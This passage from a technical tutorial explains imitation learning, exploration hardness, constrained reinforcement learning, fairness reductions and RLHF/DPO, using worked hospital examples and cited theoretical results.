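2. The current policy treats more patients, and the hospital saves the charts that come up.
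3. The physician labels each of these charts with the treatment they would have given.
4. The hospital adds the labelled charts to all the earlier ones and trains the next policy on the whole collection.
5. The hospital repeats steps 2 to 4 many times and keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In the three-state example, the first policy causes some complications, the physician labels them "A", and the next policy learns to treat them.

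How much this helps depends on whether the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. Let μ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the example μ is 1, because the physician would end the complication at the next step. If e is the learner's error rate on the charts that its own decisions produce, its extra cost is at most μHe.

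To prove this, we can compare policies in which the learner treats a patient for the first t steps and the physician takes over for the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes the cost only if the learner disagrees with the physician at that step, and then by at most μ. It takes H such moves to get from the physician's policy to the learner's. The next table compares the two bounds for H = 100 and an error rate of 0.001.

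| μ | Behaviour cloning, eH² | DAgger, μHe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |

In the last row, one mistake can ruin the whole episode even if the expert takes over, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's. DAgger protects against mistakes that compound but not against mistakes that can't be undone, so some methods have the learner consult a mentor before it acts.

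The two error rates in the table are also measured on different charts. The three-state clone has an error rate of 0.001 on the physician's charts but 0.1 on its own charts, and putting 0.1 into the second formula gives the correct cost of 10. DAgger's guarantee is useful only if the learner can reach a low error rate on its own charts.

Ross and colleagues show that it can. They treat each repetition of steps 2 to 4 as one round of online learning, where the loss is the current policy's disagreement with the physician on the charts that policy has just produced. If the learner is no-regret, its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy in the class on all the charts collected. At least one of the learner's policies must do as well as this average on the charts it produced. This takes on the order of μH rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors.

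DAgger requires more from the base learner than most reductions to classification do, because low error on one fixed distribution is not enough. The comparison also covers only policies in the class. If no policy in the class can predict the physician's choices on both ordinary charts and complications, the error rate stays high in every round.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, with a linear controller that steered from the screen image. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of data, because the expert's laps were all alike and did not show how to recover. An earlier method gradually replaces the expert with a mixture of learned policies, and its controller still fell off the track about twice per lap after 20 rounds. After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger's controller never fell off.

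In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The cloned player often got stuck right against one, because its training data contained no such position. DAgger's player reached these positions during training and learned to get out of them. On average, it covered about 3,000 of the roughly 4,250 units of distance in a stage.

A game can restart after a fall, but in a hospital, step 2 would put a half-trained policy in charge of patients. Ross and colleagues let the expert choose some of the actions, with a probability that shrinks over the rounds. This makes early rounds less dangerous, but the final policy has to act alone, so during training somebody still has to let it reach the kinds of charts it will meet later.

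### Disagreements that cost more than others

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally. In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2014) describe how this can go wrong for a car learning to drive near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert always advises going straight, which is very easy to predict. A policy that drives off the cliff immediately may therefore agree with the expert more often than one that stays on the road and sometimes steers badly.

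Their algorithm, AggreVaTe, trains on costs instead. It runs the current policy up to a random step, tries some action there, and hands control to the expert, recording the total cost from that point on. These records form a cost-sensitive classification problem, in which going over the edge is expensive whatever happens afterwards. The extra cost of the resulting policy is at most

H × (regret of the best policy in the class + average regret of the online learner),

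plus a term that vanishes as the number of rounds grows. The first regret compares the class with the best of all predictors on the collected data, and the second compares the learner with the class. Unlike DAgger's bound, this one does not count unavoidable disagreement with the expert as failure. If the hospital solves the cost-sensitive problem by regression, however, the square root returns. With ten actions, 100 steps and a total squared-loss regret of 0.0001, the main term of the bound is 6.3.

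AggreVaTe relies on the learner doing about as well as the expert after the handover, and Ross and Bagnell give an example where it does not. A short road to the destination runs between two cliffs, and a longer road is safe. The expert takes the short road without difficulty, so the recorded costs favour it, but no policy in the learner's class can stay on it. The algorithm may then choose a policy that takes the short road and eventually falls, even though another policy in the class would have arrived safely by the long road. The bound still holds because the first regret is large.

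### Counting mistakes by the episode

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard argument against learning from records alone. In 2024, Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed that behaviour cloning's loss can also grow only linearly with the horizon. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy by −log p when it gives probability p to the expert's action.

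The quadratic bound starts from the error rate per step. Their analysis instead uses the probability ρ that the learner departs from the expert at some point in an episode. The expected loss is then at most ρH, because the learner and the expert behave identically until the first departure. The second factor of H appears only when we bound ρ by eH. For the three-state clone, ρ is 0.1.

For each recorded episode, let w be the probability that the learner would have made all of the expert's choices on those charts. The logarithmic loss summed over the episode is −log w, so it measures exactly this. The proof then uses the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Between the expert's episodes and the learner's, it equals

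D² = 2 − 2 × (average of √w),

if the expert is deterministic. Because 1 − w is never more than 2(1 − √w), the probability of departing from the expert is at most D², and the loss is at most HD². The three-state clone has w = 0.9 in every episode, which gives a D² of 0.103, just above the true probability of 0.1.

It remains to show that training makes D² small. Suppose the learner searches a finite class of policies Π that contains the expert's. With probability 1 − δ, the policy with the lowest logarithmic loss on n recorded episodes satisfies

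D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n.

The horizon does not appear in the bound on D² because each episode counts as a single observation. With 22,000 candidate policies, δ = 5% and 26,000 episodes, D² is at most 0.001, so the loss over 100 steps is at most 0.1. This equals DAgger's figure in the earlier table, but the hospital never has to let an unfinished policy treat patients.

The result depends on three conditions, one of which is that the same policy applies at every step. If each of the 100 steps needs its own policy, chosen from 22,000 candidates, the logarithm of the number of combinations is 100 times as large, and the bound rises from 0.1 to 7.7. The quadratic growth then does occur, and for some problems even a learner that can question the expert throughout cannot avoid it.

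The second condition is realizability, which means that the learner can represent the expert's policy. This fails when a physician relies on how the patient looks but the learner sees only the chart, which does not record it, so no function of the chart can match the physician's policy. The third condition is that the expert is deterministic. If the expert's choices are partly random, the loss generally falls like 1/√n instead of 1/n.

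Foster, Block and Misra also proved that interaction with the expert cannot improve on this guarantee without further assumptions about the policy class. If an episode's total reward stays within a fixed range however long the episode is, that range replaces H in the bound, so the bound no longer depends on the horizon. They tested this prediction by varying episode length in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and in an Atari game. The clone's regret did not depend on the horizon in Walker2d, and it fell slightly with longer episodes in the Atari game.

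A clone trained this way may still not have learned to treat complications. Its guarantee holds because it rarely causes them and because the expert's records cover what happens without them. If an adversary or a pharmacy error gives a single new patient the wrong treatment, the clone may continue that treatment for the remaining 99 steps. DAgger's training at least includes complications. A bound on average loss in undisturbed episodes does not distinguish between the two policies.

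### Exponential errors when actions are continuous

The argument about departures from the expert assumes that the learner can match the expert's actions exactly. It can when choosing between two treatments, but not when setting a dose, because 5.001 milligrams and 5 milligrams are different actions. A learner that is always off by a thousandth of a milligram departs from the expert at the first step of every episode, so ρ is 1 and the bound is vacuous. Ideally, such small errors would stay small.

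Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that they may not. They consider stable systems, in which the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast, with or without the expert's control. For some of these systems, every smooth, deterministic imitator has an error in use that exceeds the error achievable on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with H. Adding noise that is independent of the state doesn't help. The result depends on the form of the policy, not on how it was trained, so it covers any method that learns only from the expert's data.

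Their proof uses two systems that the learner cannot tell apart. A small example shows the idea. A pump adjusts two drugs by amounts u and v above or below a standard rate, and it reads two measurements, x and y, as deviations from their targets. At the next step,

new x = cx + y + u, and new y = −0.5x + v,

where c is either 1.2 or −1.2, and the learner does not know which. In both cases the system is stable if the pump stays at the standard rate. The physician knows c and sets u = −y − cx and v = 0.5y. In every recorded episode x starts at 0, and this rule keeps it there, so the records look identical for both values of c. They show only that u is −y and that y halves at each step.

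An imitator must therefore set u to −y when x is 0. If its policy is smooth, then for small x its dose is about −y + kx for some number k, and the new x is (c + k)x. For x to shrink, k must be below −0.2 when c is 1.2 and above 0.2 when c is −1.2, so no k works for both. The best compromise is k = 0, but the deviation then grows by 20% a step in either case, and an error of 0.001 passes 1 after 38 steps. Staying at the standard rate would be safe for both values of c, but it would not imitate the physician, whose dose differs from that rate by y.

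Under the physician's rule, a deviation in x disappears at the next step. The imitator almost matches this rule on the records but turns one slightly wrong reading into a large error, so an adversary would need to tamper with the pump only once.

#### Ways around the result

Action chunking, a common practice in robotics, means predicting several actions at once and carrying them out without checking the readings in between. In the pump example, the learner could read y and plan the next four doses as −y, −y/2, −y/4 and −y/8, with matching values of v. Because it doesn't react to x during these four steps, the system's own stability shrinks a deviation in x to 16% of its size. The deviation doubles if the pump reads the measurements at every step. However, a pump that uses chunking cannot respond to an emergency until the four steps are over.

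Another possibility is to use diffusion policies, which are generative models that turn random noise into an action. The randomness can depend on the state in complicated ways. Roboticists usually justify these policies by saying that human demonstrators solve the same task in several ways. Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that diffusion policies can help even when the expert has only one way. Their theory gives weaker support here than for simple policies, since smooth random policies that use only the current state still have either an exponential error or an error that falls more slowly with data than the error on the expert's distribution.

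They compared these methods on a difficult stable system from their proof. Ordinary cloning had large compounding errors, diffusion policies did better, and those with chunks of four or eight actions did better still. Doing nothing or acting at random led to larger errors at first, but these errors stopped growing, and both approaches eventually kept the system closer to its target than any of the learned policies did.

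The remaining way to avoid exponential error is to collect better data. If x had started away from 0 in some of the pump's records, they would have included the physician's response of −cx, from which the learner could infer c. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary cloning has limited compounding error if the expert's policy is smooth and stabilises the system, and the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible states. This holds even if the system would be unstable without the expert. Without such data, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential error in unstable systems, whatever kind of policy it uses.

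A follow-up, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), studies chunking and deliberate exploration during data collection as remedies. One established form of exploration adds noise to the expert's actions during recording, so that the data include small deviations and the expert's corrections. When the actions are drug doses, this means giving patients slightly wrong doses.

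These are worst-case results. Cloning worked in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, without any growth in regret. But low error on the expert's data is not enough to determine which kind of system the learner is in.

### Learning without an expert

In reinforcement learning, the hospital has no physician to copy and must find a good policy from rewards alone. *The State of the Reduction* lists a reduction to binary classification for learners with a generative model, which is a simulator that can start from any state and try any action. If the classifiers have an error rate of e, the resulting policy's expected reward is within (H + 1)e/2 of the best possible.

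The quantity (H + 1)/2 is the average number of steps left in an episode, counting the current one. The bound is therefore what one would expect if the total reward were at most 1, spread evenly over the steps, and each mistake could lose all the reward from that step on. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bound is about 0.05, or 5% of the maximum total reward.

The training examples are hard to produce. The label for a chart is the best action, and finding it by simulation can require following every possible sequence of later actions. With ten treatments and five steps left, there are 100,000 sequences. Policy search by dynamic programming, which Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues introduced in 2003, takes much less computation if the hospital knows which states a near-optimal policy would visit at each step.

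The method works backwards from the last step. It first draws states for that step and trains a classifier to choose the action with the highest immediate reward. It then draws states for the step before, tries actions there, uses the first classifier to choose the last action, and trains a second classifier on the total rewards. For 100 steps it trains 100 classifiers, without ever searching over sequences. The reduction is adaptive, since a poor classifier for the last step distorts the rewards used to train all the earlier ones. Its guarantee also depends on whether the supplied states cover those the final policy will reach. If they omit a complication that the policy will cause, the classifiers will be untrained for it.

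*Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, a history of these methods on Langford's site, lists what each one assumes. Some need the state distribution of an optimal policy, and others need a generative model, the ability to reset to an earlier state, or an optimal policy to consult during training. Each of these assumptions removes most of the learner's need to explore.

### Exploration can be harder than prediction

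Without such help, a good predictor may not be enough. In *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) studied this question in block MDPs. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In a block MDP, the patient is always in one of a few hidden conditions. The chart can be long and detailed, and it always identifies the condition. The learner has a class of candidate rules for reading the condition from the chart but does not know which is correct.

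The main problem is computing time, not data. The number of episodes needed grows with the number of conditions and the logarithm of the number of rules, which is only about 21 for a billion rules. But a computer that has to try the rules one by one needs time proportional to the number of rules itself. Golowich and colleagues therefore asked whether a learner with a fast regression oracle could also explore quickly. The oracle receives charts with labels whose average depends only on the hidden condition, and learns to predict that average.

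Exploration here means finding a small set of policies that together reach every hidden condition about as often as any policy could, including conditions that a hospital would never want a patient to be in. Golowich and colleagues constructed a family of block MDPs in which, under a cryptographic assumption, exploration takes longer than regression by a factor larger than any fixed power of the problem's size.

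#### Why combining two clues is harder

A simplified version of their proof uses two hidden conditions, 0 and 1, and two-step episodes. Each chart contains a random string of bits and one extra bit, the clue. The clue is the parity (0 if the sum is even, 1 if it is odd) of the condition plus the string's bits at certain secret positions, flipped with probability 49%. The chart also contains the condition in encrypted form, so it determines the condition, but only somebody who knows the secret can work it out.

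In regression, each chart comes with a label. Suppose the label equals the condition 75% of the time. Adding it to the clue cancels the condition and leaves the secret parity with a noise level of 49.5%. An exploring learner has no labels, so it can only compare the two charts from one episode, whose conditions are related through the action it took. Combining their clues also cancels the condition, but the two 49% noise levels compound, so the result is wrong 49.98% of the time.

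The cryptographic assumption is that finding the secret positions becomes drastically harder as the noise approaches 50%. Regression involves the easier version, with less noise, and exploration involves the harder one. The full proof uses longer episodes because a learner acting at random reaches both conditions fairly often in two steps.

A second theorem applies to learners that pursue a reward. Under another standard cryptographic assumption, there are block MDPs for which any algorithm that uses a regression oracle needs either exponential time or exponentially accurate predictions. In these problems, every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same distribution of hidden conditions. The learner therefore cannot find two groups of charts that differ usefully, so it has no informative labels to give the oracle, and even an excellent predictor hardly helps.

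These theorems concern specially constructed problems. Several common cases do reduce to regression, and Golowich and colleagues list three. With a horizon of one step, random actions explore well enough, which is why the contextual bandit reductions work. If each action has a fixed effect on the hidden condition, the learner can explore using fixed sequences of actions. If a dataset already covers everything that any policy could reach, no exploration is necessary. Such coverage is a strong requirement, and it matters again when the reward comes from people's preferences.

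#### Which oracles suffice

In *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, Rohatgi and Foster (2025) showed that an oracle called two-context regression is enough for exploring block MDPs in ordinary episodes. It predicts a label from a pair of charts, when the label's average depends on the hidden conditions behind both. For example, it could estimate from two consecutive charts which treatment the patient received in between. Every episode provides such labels, so the learner no longer has to invent them. Rohatgi and Foster also proved that, under a mild condition on the class of rules, any efficient method of exploring these problems yields an efficient method for two-context regression, so a weaker oracle would not be enough.

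Ordinary regression on single charts suffices under the same condition if the learner can return to any chart it has seen and try something else. This is often possible in a video game or a simulator, but not when treating patients.

| Problem | How the learner gets data | What suffices |
|---|---|---|
| One decision per patient | Ordinary episodes | Regression on single charts |
| Block MDP, actions with fixed effects | Ordinary episodes | Regression on single charts |
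| Block MDP | A dataset that covers every policy | Regression on single charts |
| Block MDP | Ordinary episodes | Regression on pairs of charts |
| Block MDP | Episodes with resets | Regression on single charts |

The results in the last two rows do not extend to every problem researchers want to solve. In a low-rank MDP, a more general model, a chart can correspond to a blend of several hidden factors instead of exactly one condition. Rohatgi and Foster give cryptographic evidence that the equivalent of single-chart regression is not enough to explore these models, even with resets.

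## Safety limits turned into prices or rewards

The reinforcement-learning methods described so far maximise a single reward. A hospital usually has limits as well, such as a cap on serious side effects. Constrained reinforcement learning maximises reward while keeping expected cost under a limit, and many of its methods turn this problem back into ordinary reward maximisation.

### Putting a price on cost

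Suppose a hospital can treat its patients gently or aggressively, and wants an average cost of at most 1 per patient.

| Policy | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 4 | 0 |
| Aggressive | 10 | 2 |
| Even mixture of the two | 7 | 1 |

The Lagrangian method charges a price λ for each unit of cost:

1. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm finds the policy with the highest score, which is reward − λ × cost.
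2. The hospital measures that policy's average cost.
3. It raises λ if the cost is over the limit and lowers λ if the cost is under it, but never below zero.
4. It repeats these steps with the new price.

If the price starts at 0 and changes each round by half the difference between cost and limit, the aggressive policy scores higher for six rounds. The price is then 3, and both policies score 4. From then on, the price moves back and forth around 3 and the algorithm keeps switching between the two policies.

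For any price λ, the highest score plus λ × limit is an upper bound on the best reward possible within the limit, because the penalty on a policy that meets the limit is at most λ × limit. The duality gap is the lowest of these bounds minus that best reward. In the example, a price of 3 gives the lowest bound, 4 + 3 = 7. The even mixture earns 7, so the gap is zero.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that this holds for constrained reinforcement learning in general. The paper assumes that rewards and costs are bounded, that some policy stays strictly within every limit (Slater's condition), and that the learner may use any randomised policy. The proof relies on the fact that for any mixture of two policies, there is a single policy that takes each action in each situation exactly as often. If the hospital could use only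 the gentle or the aggressive policy, without mixing, the best reward within the limit would be 4 and the gap would be 3.

A neural network cannot represent every randomised policy. If it can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε, the gap is at most

(largest reward + total price × largest cost) × ε / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. With rewards and costs of at most 1, a price of 3, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.4, when the total reward could be as high as 100. Paternain and colleagues caution that the networks in common use may not be this flexible, since many output only the mean and perhaps the variance of an action.

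In a test of the method, a simulated agent could reach its goal by a short, unsafe bridge or a longer, safe one, and had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The agent learned to take the safe bridge. The gap disappeared when an exact solver carried out step 1. With very coarse policies, the agent could not learn the task.

The duality gap can also reappear when the limit must hold under the worst of several possible models of the environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive gap that disappears only when there is no uncertainty about the model.

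### Why the limit holds only on average

Even with a zero gap, the right price may not lead to the right policy. At a price of 3, the gentle policy, the aggressive policy and every mixture of them have the same score, so maximizing the score does not single out the even mixture. If the hospital stops and keeps the latest policy, it gets either a cost of 2 or a reward of only 4. It can instead save the policies from all the rounds and draw one at random for each patient. After 600 rounds, the average cost of this mixture is about 1.01, and the slight excess comes from the first six rounds.

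The even mixture meets the limit of 1 on average. But if every aggressive treatment has a cost of exactly 2, half the patients incur a cost of 2. If a cost of 1 is harmless and a cost of 2 is fatal, the guarantee does not protect those patients.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues showed in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that the difficulty arises in very simple tasks. In a hospital version of their example, a nurse must spend at least a third of the time in each of two wards, and as much of the rest as possible at a central station. From the station the nurse must go to one of the wards, and from a ward the nurse can stay or return. Choosing between the two options by coin toss at every step is optimal, and the nurse then spends a third of the time in each place.

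No fixed set of rewards makes this policy the only best one. Suppose time at the station earns 1 per step. If time in each ward earns less than 1, the nurse does best by returning to the station whenever possible, which leaves only half the time for the two wards combined. If one ward earns more than 1 and more than the other, the nurse does best by staying there forever. If both earn exactly 1, all policies are equally good.

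Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by training a policy that takes the current prices as an input, and by updating the prices while the policy is in use, so that they track how far each ward has fallen behind. They prove that the long-run averages meet every limit with probability 1, and that the reward comes close to the best possible if the prices change in small steps. In a simulation with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. The guarantee is stronger than a limit on expected cost because it applies to each run, but it still allows the nurse to neglect a ward for a while and make up the time later.

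*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) penalizes harm to individuals. A patient counts as harmed if the chosen treatment leads to a worse outcome than a reference treatment would have. In the paper's example, four patients each face two choices between surgery and medication. Choosing surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but harms patients in half the cases. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and harms them in a quarter of cases. The second plan scores higher if the penalty is more than 4 times the harm rate.

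The harm rate is difficult to estimate because nobody observes both outcomes for the same patient. Li and colleagues therefore have to assume how strongly the two outcomes are correlated. Suppose surgery is better by 1 on average and each outcome has a standard deviation of 2. Under their formula for normally distributed outcomes, surgery harms 36% of patients if the correlation is 0 and 13% if it is 0.9. They cannot tell from the data which correlation is right, so they recommend trying a range of values.

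### Fair classification by the same method

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) uses prices to reduce fair classification to cost-sensitive classification. Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to decide who receives home visits and wants to select the same share of men as of women, a requirement called demographic parity. If the current classifier selects a larger share of men, the algorithm raises the cost of a "yes" for men, lowers it for women, and calls the oracle for a new classifier.

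The procedure is a game in which a no-regret learner sets a penalty weight for each fairness condition and the oracle responds with the best classifier for those weights. The procedure outputs a random mixture of the classifiers from all rounds. Let B be the largest total weight allowed, and let ν be the most that either player could still gain by changing its choice. Apart from sampling error, the mixture's error rate is at most 2ν above that of the best fair mixture, and it violates each fairness condition by at most (1 + 2ν)/B.

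With B = 100 and ν = 0.01, these figures are 0.02 and about 0.01. For two groups, the algorithm may need up to 2.6 billion rounds to reach them by the theorem's bound, but it checks its progress and stops as soon as it can. In experiments on four datasets about income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations, the reduction generally matched or beat three earlier methods.

As with the cost limit, the mixture can be fair even when the individual classifiers are not. One classifier might select 30% of men and 10% of women, and another 10% of men and 30% of women. Choosing between them at random for each patient, with equal probability, selects 20% of each group on average. But two patients with identical charts may get different decisions, and choosing one classifier at random and using it for every patient would favour one sex by 20 percentage points.

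A hospital that wants a single fixed classifier can try a grid of penalty weights for the fairness limits and keep the classifier with the best trade-off, at some loss of accuracy or fairness. This is practical for two groups, but with four the grid needs three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which requires groups to have equal selection rates among people with the same true label.

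The method cannot impose calibration, because its constraints compare averages over groups fixed in advance, such as all women. Calibration concerns groups defined by the predictor's forecasts, such as all patients with a forecast of 70%, and these groups change whenever the predictor changes.

### Limits in contextual bandits

In a contextual bandit problem, the hospital has to learn the costs of treatments while using them. *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* reduces this problem to regression. For each patient, the oracle predicts the reward and cost of every treatment. The algorithm scores each treatment as predicted reward minus price × predicted cost. It passes the scores to SquareCB, which picks a treatment at random, giving higher-scoring treatments a higher probability. The price depends on the total cost so far.

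The analysis assumes that rewards and costs are both realizable, and that the oracle's total squared error for each is at most R. An adversary may choose the patients. The bounds depend on what the comparison policy must satisfy. The table gives these bounds for K treatments and T patients, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Requirement on the comparison policy | Regret | Total violation |
|---|---|---|
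| Expected cost of at most 0 for each patient | √K × T^(3/4) × R^(1/4) | √K × T^(3/4) × R^(1/4) |
| Never a positive cost | √(KTR) | √(KTR) |
| Total cost within a budget B, with no negative costs | √(KTR) | √(KTR) + B |

With ten treatments, a million patients and R = 20, the bounds in the first row are about 210,000, or 21% per patient. The regret in the other rows is about 14,000, the same as for SquareCB without limits.

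In the first row, the total adds up signed costs, so a cost of −1 for one patient cancels a cost of +1 for another, and no violation is counted. In the second row, the algorithm replaces every negative cost with zero before adding, so violations can't be canceled. This protection requires a comparison policy that never incurs a positive cost with any patient, even by chance. In the third row, there are no negative costs to cancel the positive ones.

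With the settings in the proof for the second row, the bound on total violation for a million patients is about 1.7 million, which is more than the 1 million they could possibly incur. The price also rises so slowly that, even if every patient incurred the maximum cost of 1, it would be only about 0.06 at the end. For 100 million patients, the bound falls to 0.22 per patient. So although the theorem shows that the average violation eventually goes to zero, it gives a hospital of ordinary size no protection.

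### Certifying the training data

If the hospital must learn from old records, it can filter out unsafe episodes before training. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) does this without needing a recorded cost for every step. The method learns a safety score from pairs of short clips, with each pair labelled only with which clip is safer. It then checks the score against 200 randomly chosen episodes, each with a yes-or-no label for whether the total cost went over budget.

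The check starts with the 15% of episodes that have the best scores and moves on to larger selections, stopping at the first one that fails a statistical test. At the usual setting, a selection passes only if there is strong evidence that at most 25% of its episodes are unsafe. If the first selection contains 30 labelled episodes, at most 4 of them can be unsafe for it to pass. The method then trains a policy by behaviour cloning on the largest selection that passed. If none passed, it reports this and trains the policy on a cautious selection without a certificate.

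The probability of certifying a selection that is more than 25% unsafe is at most 10%. This distribution-free guarantee needs no assumptions about how the episodes arose or how good the score is. But more than 10% of the certificates issued can still be wrong. On one task, the method issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of repeated draws of the labelled episodes, and every certificate was wrong.

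The resulting policies kept their average cost within budget on 12 of 15 simulated robot tasks, compared with 2 of 15 for cloning all the data. The method issued certificates on only four tasks. Haroon and Fleming also retrained a stronger learner on certified selections for those four tasks, and all 36 runs were safe. The same learner had gone over budget on two of those tasks when it used all the data.

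The certificate covers the training data, not the policy. On a swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, but the cloned policy had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. Even when a policy's average cost is within budget, individual episodes can exceed it. Haroon and Fleming tested the policies directly and estimated a 22% probability that an episode would go over budget across the 15 tasks, compared with 63% when cloning all episodes.

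### What a single reward cannot express

All the price methods assume that a designer can write the requirement as a reward or a cost. Abel and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks can't be expressed with any Markov reward, which is a reward that depends only on the current state and action.

Suppose a nurse gives one injection on each of two days and must not use the same arm twice, and the state records only the day. The acceptable plans are left-right and right-left, and the unacceptable plans are left-left and right-right. Each pair of plans uses each arm once on each day, so the two pairs have the same combined reward. The acceptable plans therefore cannot both score higher than the unacceptable ones.

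Enlarging the state solves this problem. If the chart also records yesterday's arm, a reward of 1 for switching arms expresses the task. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that Abel and colleagues' negative results concern rewards that are Markov in the original state space.

Another solution is to use several rewards at once, which can always characterise a set of deterministic policies, according to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023). Here, two limits are enough: at most one injection in each arm. But these limits can fail when the policy is random. A nurse who tosses a coin each day to choose the arm gives an average of one injection in each, which meets both limits, but uses the same arm twice half the time.

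Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward to rank all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best policy. They prove that, except in trivial cases, no Markov reward can do this when the task is to maximise one reward while keeping another above a threshold.

For example, under the cost limit, the even mixture of the gentle and aggressive policies is best, the gentle policy is second and the aggressive one is last. But if the hospital draws one of the two policies at random for each episode, the mixture's expected reward is halfway between theirs. No reward can therefore rank the mixture above both, even if it depends on the episode's whole history. This doesn't contradict the zero duality gap, which concerns the best achievable value and not the ranking of policies.

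Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for aversion to risk. Someone might prefer a certain total reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, which averages 5.5. In general, no Markov reward can reproduce this kind of preference when the agent maximizes its average total. Enlarging the state to include the total so far does help in this case, because the designer can then reward each increase in the square root of the total. The certain 5 then scores about 2.2, and the gamble averages about 1.7.

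Some safety requirements concern what could happen, whether or not it does. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* describes two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches. Every Markov reward gives them the same value, even if only one would handle that state correctly. Skalse and Abate discuss the instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. In any one environment that the designer fully understands, a reward can express this instruction, for example by penalising every treatment with irreversible effects. But no single reward expresses it in all environments, and a learner in an unfamiliar hospital has no list of irreversible treatments. Adding the patient's history to the state does not provide that list, because a record of what happened does not show what was still possible.

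## From human preferences to a reward model to a policy

People can often tell which of two results is better even when nobody can write the requirement down as a reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models, learns the reward from such comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides RLHF into three parts: collecting preferences, training a reward model on them, and optimising a policy to score well without drifting too far from a reference model. RLHF is a chain of reductions because each part prepares a simpler problem for the next.

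Suppose the hospital wants a language model that answers patients' messages. The message takes the place of the chart, and the reply is the action. Supervised training on good replies written by staff produces the reference model. The remaining steps, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe them, are:

1. The reference model writes two replies to each message, and a person chooses the better one.
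2. A reward model learns to predict these choices.
3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a policy to maximise the average score from the reward model, minus a penalty for leaving the reference model.

Step 2 is binary classification. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every reply y has a reward r(y), and that people prefer y to y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A reward gap of 0 means a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training the reward model minimises the logistic loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This step resembles ranking with a pairwise classifier, but the policy in step 3 depends on the sizes of the reward gaps as well as on the order of the replies.

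The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's own replies. Here π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to a reply. The policy with the highest penalised score is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives two replies equally often, and people prefer the first one 80% of the time, which means a reward gap of log 4, or about 1.39. With β = 1, the best policy gives the first reply 80% of the time. With β = 0.5 it does so 94% of the time, and with β = 0.1 all but about once in a million times.

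### DPO: two steps in one

Calculating Z would require a sum over every possible reply, so RLHF has to search for the best policy by generating replies and scoring them. Rafailov and colleagues avoid this search with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which solves the formula for the reward instead:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Z depends on the message but not on the reply, so it cancels from the difference between two replies to the same message. Every policy therefore implies a set of reward gaps, and the hospital can train the policy directly on the comparisons by minimising

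−log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))).

In the example with β = 0.5, this loss is lowest when the policy favours the first reply by 16 to 1, the same 94% as before. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and it matched or outperformed existing methods. DPO removes a training stage, but the policy still relies on a reward learned from the same comparisons, so it is exposed to the same errors.

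### When preferences can replace rewards

Some comparisons do not determine the best policy, however many the hospital collects. Suppose treatment A always leads to a partial recovery, while treatment B leads to a full recovery half the time and to none the other half. If people always choose the better of two outcomes, their choices show only that they prefer a full recovery to a partial one and a partial one to none. Treatment A is better if a partial recovery is worth 0.6 of a full one, and B is better if it is worth 0.4, but the comparisons are identical either way.

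*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) proves that the best policy can be impossible to identify when people are this consistent, or when the link function, the curve that converts reward gaps into choice probabilities, is unknown. With a known curve such as σ, we can calculate the size of the gap from the share of people who choose the worse outcome.

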